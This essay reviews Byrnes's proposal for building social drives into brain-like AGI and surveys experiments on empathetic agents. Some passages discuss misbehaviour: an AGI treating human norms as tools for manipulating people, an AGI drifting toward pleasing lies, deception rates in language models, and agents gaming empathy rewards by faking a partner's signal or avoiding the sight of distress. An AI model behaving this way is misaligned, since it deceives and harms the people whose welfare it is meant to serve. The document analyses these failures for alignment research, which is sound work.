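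A constant f creates a problem that he doesn't discuss. If a thief is as pleased as his victim is upset, and both matter equally to the AGI, the two rewards cancel. Sympathy alone would then give the AGI no reason to prevent the theft. Approval Reward might provide one if the people the AGI admires dislike stealing, but more of its behaviour would then depend on who those people are.

Omitting an emotion could also damage the AGI's ability to read that emotion in others. An AGI that never felt anger would have no data for training a concept finder for anger. Like the people born without pain who underrated injuries when the victim was silent, it might notice shouting but miss quiet resentment.

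Byrnes considers keeping the machine's spite very low. If it never exceeded 0.05, the machine's concept finder would learn to output 0.05 for the strongest spite it detected in anyone. Multiplying the output by 20 would restore the scale, but also multiply any errors by 20. He also suggests allowing spite only during training. The concept finder would then have to stop learning once the spite was gone, or it would gradually unlearn the concept. A third possibility is to leave spite out and label the concept with interpretability tools.

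### Should innate reactions keep updating?

Each of these solutions depends on when learning stops. Byrnes treats this as a general difficulty and calls it "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some system gives an AGI correct labels for good and bad, or honest and dishonest, and the AGI's gut reactions learn from them. If the reactions keep learning, they will eventually learn from wrong labels in some new situation, perhaps one created by a new technology. If they stop learning, the AGI's understanding will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did.

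Hugh's approval shows how both can happen. Suppose a predictor of reward has two inputs, "my answer is honest" and "Hugh is pleased", whose connections start at 0. As long as honest answers please Hugh, the two inputs share the credit and each connection reaches 0.5. Later the AGI comes across lies that please him and truths that don't. If it keeps learning, the connection for Hugh's pleasure rises to 1 and the one for honesty falls to 0. Freezing the predictor before this happened would preserve some of the AGI's attachment to honesty, although a pleasing lie would score as well as an unwelcome truth. And if the AGI later reorganised its ideas about language and belief, the input to the frozen connection might no longer represent anything we would call honesty.

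Byrnes doubts that freezing at the right moment would work, because he doesn't expect sincere goodness to develop before the tricks do.

The dilemma is worst for labels that programmers attach by hand, because the programmers have to decide when to check and replace them, whereas a brain constantly gets new information about its own pleasure and pain. One reader asked whether a person who saw no human face for months, even in pictures, would lose the ability to react to other people's feelings. Byrnes replied that his theory makes no firm prediction, because the concepts might drift much more slowly than that. Adults can still understand decades-old memories, which suggests that concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. But if an AGI learned much faster than a person, its concepts could change as much in a short time as a person's do over decades.

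A related problem is that designers can't be sure the AGI will keep a value such as the wrongness of torture unless they lock it in, but doing so prevents moral growth and may make the AGI brittle. Byrnes says he kept switching between the options in both problems because each had a flaw. He now thinks these problems are facts of life that people face too. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the reactions keep learning and leave the values open, as in humans, and trust the AGI to use foresight to protect what it cares about.

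That trust makes sense only if the AGI already cares about the right things when it starts to look ahead. Byrnes would also gain time by having the AGI think about the risks and discuss them with people before anyone uses it to invent radical new technology. He concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could severely change the AGI's concepts even without new technology.

### Does upbringing do most of the work?

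A critic could accept the whole form and still say that it describes the less important part. Children learn from the people around them whom to pity, what counts as an insult and when to say sorry. On this view, most of the specification for a decent adult is in the upbringing, which a circuit diagram leaves out. Loeb (2024), in *Necessity Was the Mother of Human Cultural Invention*, offers some support by describing humans as unique in lacking or ignoring the instincts that define other animals' social lives. Heyes's account of the mind gives culture a similarly large role.

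Parts of the form support the critic. The entry for necessary experiences is almost empty, though for people it would cover most of childhood. Byrnes's examples of bees and idols also suggest that culture can change what people sympathize with without any change in their genes.

Byrnes accepts that culture matters and needs careful thought, but he thinks genes account for a large part of what adults want. He compares genes to the adjustable settings in an AGI's source code, and an adult's character to the trained result. His stronger argument is that culture can only shape a learner who cares about it. The AGI in his scenario could learn every human norm and treat the norms as facts about how to manipulate people, so teaching it more about kindness wouldn't make it kind.

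Humans learn a lot, but that doesn't show that they have few instincts. Loeb's phrase "lacking or ignoring" covers two different cases, since someone who ignores an urge still has it. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026), a theoretical preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, disputes the assumption that more learning must mean less instinct.

The argument about caring is a convincing reason to build in some social drive, but the argument from genes is weaker. Heritability studies compare people who nearly all had a human upbringing, so they can't show how much that shared upbringing contributes. An engineer couldn't use human data to predict how an AGI would turn out if it had the right circuits but was brought up wrongly. Researchers could vary the reward function and the upbringing separately in artificial agents, which they can't do with children.

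## Trying out social drives in artificial agents

Before anyone builds a brain-like AGI, engineers can find out whether a social drive works as specified. They can put a small version of the drive in a simulated agent and see whether the agent helps others.

The usual experiment takes place in a simple computer game. Each agent learns by trial and error from a reward r for meeting its own needs, such as finding food. The researchers then add a social term F that depends on how the others are doing, so that agent i learns from

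uᵢ = rᵢ + F(others).

Researchers also train agents without a social term, because an agent can help by accident. In a game from *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent without this term freed a trapped person in 98.7% of episodes, because smashing the person's vat shortened its own route. When the rescue required a detour, the agent almost never rescued the person.

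### Rewards for fairness and influence

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of inequality. Each agent tracks everyone's recent rewards in a fading total e, and its social term for a group of N agents is

F = −α/(N − 1) × Σ max(0, eⱼ − eᵢ) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(0, eᵢ − eⱼ).

Here α sets the agent's penalty for being behind others, and β sets its penalty for being ahead. In the game Clean Up, apples stop growing if waste fills a river, but cleaning the river earns nothing. An agent penalized for being ahead has a reason to take its turn cleaning. In Commons Harvest, where overeating destroys the apple patches, an agent penalized for being behind has a reason to punish others that overeat.

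This tests comparison, as in Byrnes's envy rule, rather than compassion. The agents also don't have to infer each other's feelings, because the simulator gives each one the others' true rewards.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) avoided those true rewards by paying agents for influence. The reward measures how far an agent's action changes the probabilities of another's next action. If a partner normally cleans half the time but cleans 90% of the time after you step aside, your influence is

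0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

An agent would earn the same reward by driving its partner away from the river, so this reward is closer to Cannell's empowerment than to anything in Byrnes's circuit.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, kept the social terms but withheld other agents' true rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. Byrnes's concept finder also learns only from its owner and is then applied to other people. But the agents get a lot of help, because each receives the others' observations during training, as if you could see through Zoe's eyes.

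The agents learned to cooperate in all three games tested. In Clean Up with five agents, those that valued one another's true rewards collected the most apples (1,530), but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used their own reward models collected about 12% fewer apples, but split both the cleaning and the apples about equally.

Inequity aversion worked less well when agents were given one another's true rewards than when they estimated them. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Under a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether. The successful agents also estimated one another's future rewards, which the agents with true rewards didn't, so the comparison doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones. When each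 agent could see only part of the map, it misjudged who was ahead, and cooperation collapsed.

Mohamed and colleagues also had two of the five agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The other agents kept judging these two by their own tastes. Rewards were still divided more evenly than among agents that knew one another's true rewards, but the two that valued apples more ate only about as many as the others.

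### Coupling one agent's hunger to another's

A more direct test of compassion makes one agent's hunger count as part of another's. Yoshida and Man (2025) based the simplest game in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. At each step, one agent either eats or passes food to a partner that can't get any itself. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at every step. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the episode ends for both.

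The agent's drive D is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and its reward is the amount by which D falls. Coupling changes the drive to

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner,

so feeding a hungry partner earns about 0.5 × (3.00 − 0.05) ≈ 1.47.

The researchers trained each version of the agent 20 times. Agents that could see the partner's energy but had no coupling rarely passed food. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive. If they couldn't see the partner's energy, they overfed it to be safe, and if they could, they passed food mostly when the partner needed it. Coupled agents also helped their partners in two larger worlds. In one, an agent fetched food for a partner too weak to move.

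Knowledge alone did not lead agents to help, which agrees with Byrnes, but the design almost guarantees this result because an uncoupled agent gains nothing by sharing. The experiment tests the last step of his circuit, r = f × a × p, with the product of friendship and arousal (f × a) fixed at 0.5.

An earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), used the partner's true energy throughout. The 2025 paper adds a test in which the agent has to infer it. A fixed network turns each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers. The agent learns to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applies what it learned to the partner's expression.

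In a world where the agent had to carry food along a line, pairs lasted 2,812 steps on average when the agent saw the decoded energy and had the coupling, but only 342 without the coupling. This setup comes close to a concept finder, but both agents have the same expression network, so the partner's expression always means what the agent's own would. Survival is also a poor measure of understanding, because coupled agents that couldn't see the partner's energy lasted 2,147 steps with a trained decoder and 1,628 with an untrained one.

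### Pain, colours and a smashed vat

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds its agents from simulated brain regions. Its 2022 model, described in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, has an artificial form of pain. An agent that hits a dangerous object starts moving in the wrong direction, and the mismatch between expected and actual movement counts as pain. Pain turns the agent red. When it sees its own colour a moment later, the connections between its neurons for seeing red and those for showing red grow stronger. The neurons for showing red are already connected to those for pain, so seeing another agent turn red can then activate its own pain neurons.

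Some of the model's neurons fire only when the agent itself shows the emotion, which lets the agent tell its own pain from another's. Byrnes's gate has a similar function. The rescue task copies Ben-Ami Bartal's experiments with trapped rats but uses a switch instead of the door.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave an empathetic agent conflicting incentives. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching its own goal, lost 1 per step, and got an internal reward when its partner turned from red to green. The researchers varied the agent's empathy by inhibiting its emotion neurons.

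| Firing rate of the emotion neurons | Episodes out of ten in which the agent helped |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

Agents with moderate empathy helped less often when the spot where they could relieve their partner was farther away. This is a useful test of the gain on a drive, and shows that a weak drive can have no visible effect. Agents with the most empathy helped steadily, which is less surprising because the researchers set the empathy reward to outweigh the agent's own task.

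The vat game comes from the same group and from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside. The agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no explicit reward for a rescue. It can fall into a vat itself and stay stuck, so it learns what being trapped does to its prospects. To measure those prospects, it makes up random rewards and learns a value Qᵢ for each. Its empathy bonus for an action a is the average over i of

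Qᵢ(other's position, a) − Qᵢ(other's position, do nothing).

A trapped person can't reach any of the imaginary rewards, so smashing the vat raises the average. The bonus raised the rescue rate from 0 to 99.8% in a layout that required a detour. But in a layout with nobody to rescue, the agent smashed nearly every vat with or without the bonus, until Tong and colleagues added a penalty for damage.

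This tests whether an agent can value someone else's situation through its own experience. But the agent values the other's freedom of action rather than their feelings, so it would presumably smash the vat even if the person inside were happy there.

All these agents treat their partners as friends. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead makes empathy depend on relationships that the agents learn. Its agents cooperate by giving gifts, while protecting themselves from partners that exploit them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Byrnes's friend-enemy parameter, but an agent that stops giving gifts has only become indifferent, whereas Byrnes's parameter can make an agent want the other to suffer.

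### Making self and other overlap

AE Studio, an American technology company, has tried a different approach in language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), researchers give a model one prompt about itself and a matching prompt about someone else. They then adjust the model to reduce the difference, D(A_self, A_other), between its internal activity on the first prompt, A_self, and on the second, A_other.

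They then tested it on a story in which a would-be burglar asks which room contains the valuable item. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each trained model on 250 examples. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest of three models, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in the two larger ones.

The result shows that overlap can change behaviour, but it is weak evidence of anything like compassion, because being honest with a burglar isn't kind to the owner. The model might also have learned to answer "where should I send him?" as if the question were "where would I go?".

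Byrnes's objection to empathy by default applies here too. A system that keeps learning from its own rewards will separate "me" from "Bob" again wherever doing so increases its reward. Under AE Studio's approach, engineers can respond by continuing the overlap training. That option isn't open to Millidge, who relies on overlap arising by itself. But an AI needs the distinction for ordinary tasks, such as working out whether it or Bob has the key. The engineers would have to remove the distinction where it leads to deception and keep it everywhere else, and they can't tell these cases apart using a single measure of overlap.

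Overlap can also appear without anyone designing it in. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad and found units that responded both to a player's own distress and to its partner's. These units appeared when the network was neither too large nor too small for the task, which supports Millidge's argument that sharing saves storage. But the networks learned from labelled examples instead of rewards, so the study can't show that overlap makes an agent want to help.

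### What the agents don't have to work out

Few of these agents have to do anything like noticing that a colleague who looks calm is stressed. The table lists what each agent receives and which part of Byrnes's proposal it tests.

| Experiment | What the agent receives about others | Part of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | True rewards | Comparison, as in envy |
| Jaques and colleagues | Their actions | None directly |
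| Mohamed and colleagues | Their observations and actions | Judging others by a model of oneself |
| Yoshida and Man, main runs | True energy | Reward from another's welfare |
| Yoshida and Man, final test | An expression identical to its own | Concept finder |
| Zhao and colleagues | A colour that indicates distress | Concept finder and gain |
| Tong and colleagues | Exact position on a fully visible map | Valuing another's situation |
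| AE Studio | A written description | Overlapping concepts |

None of them combines a crude person detector with a gate that also controls learning, and none tests Approval Reward. Two agents that want each other's approval might just keep praising each other. Byrnes's theory suggests that people tire of this because guaranteed admiration stops raising their arousal, so an experiment on approval would need agents whose arousal can vary.

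### Signs of failure

An agent may stop helping when its partner looks unfamiliar. Experimenters can test for this by changing the partner's colour or expression network after training. They should also record the agent's internal activity. If its person detector doesn't activate, the agent hasn't noticed the partner. If the detector activates but the agent's estimate of the partner's feelings doesn't change, the agent has noticed the partner but can't read its feelings.

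An agent may also learn to avoid the sight of distress, as people sometimes do. Most of the games don't allow this, because the social term applies wherever the agent looks. If an agent in the food-sharing game could close its eyes, and D_partner then counted as zero, closing them to a hungry partner would earn 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50, slightly more than the 1.47 for feeding it.

The agent may also change the signal instead of the partner's condition. For example, Zhao's game could include a bucket of green paint two steps from the agent, with the real rescue six steps away. If painting the partner green brings the same internal reward as rescuing it, the agent saves four steps by using the paint and leaves the partner in pain.

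Rewarding an agent for relieving its partner's distress could lead it to hurt the partner first. The coupled drive avoids this because making the partner hungry loses the agent 1.47 in reward, and feeding the partner only restores that amount. Rewarding relief without penalising new distress would bring back the incentive to hurt the partner.

### A minimal experiment

A small experiment could test the full mechanism. Two agents live in a room with food, hot plates and a few balls. When an agent gets burned, it cries out and jerks away, and it can hear and see itself do so. Each agent's world model learns to predict what the agent will see, hear and feel next, and forms its own unlabelled concepts as it learns. The person detector is a fixed filter that fires at anything roughly the right size that starts moving by itself, so a ball on a spring will sometimes set it off.

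In the pseudocode below, z is the activity of the world model, v and b are the readout's adjustable weights, and k stands for friendship and arousal, which stay constant.

```
each step:
    if the person detector fires:
        open the gate for 3 steps
    if the gate is open:
        z = world model's activity, own-body signals hidden
        p = v · z + b
        social reward = k * p
    otherwise:
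        z = world model's activity, own-body signals included
        adjust v and b to predict own comfort
        social reward = 0
    reward = own comfort gained + social reward
```

The main outcome would be the partner's actual burns and hunger. The simulator would record them, but the agent could not observe them and its reward would not be computed from them. The experimenters would compare six versions of the agent.

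| Version | Expected result if the mechanism works |
|---|---|
| Complete | Helps, and keeps helping |
| Readout keeps learning while the gate is open | Helps at first, then less and less |
| Gate always open, with a fixed readout | Treats thoughts of its own pain as somebody else's |
| Readout trained on the partner's cries | Helps only when it hears a cry |
| Partner's true state supplied | Helps at least as well as the complete version |
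| No social reward | Helps only by accident |

Twenty runs of each, as in the food-sharing game, makes 120 runs. Afterwards, the experimenters could repaint the partner, play a recorded cry from an empty corner, and give the agent a visor it can lower.

The most informative test would put the partner on a hot plate behind soundproof glass, strapped down so it can't jerk away. An agent that has learned from its own burns should still try to switch off the plate, while one that has learned only from hearing cries should walk past.

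If the complete version walks past too, the room may have been too simple for the world model to form a concept of being burned that is separate from the cry. The experimenters could check by fitting a linear probe to the world model's activity recorded while the agent watches the silent partner. If the probe distinguishes a hot plate from a cold one and the agent's own readout doesn't, the world model has the concept and the proposed way of finding it has failed.
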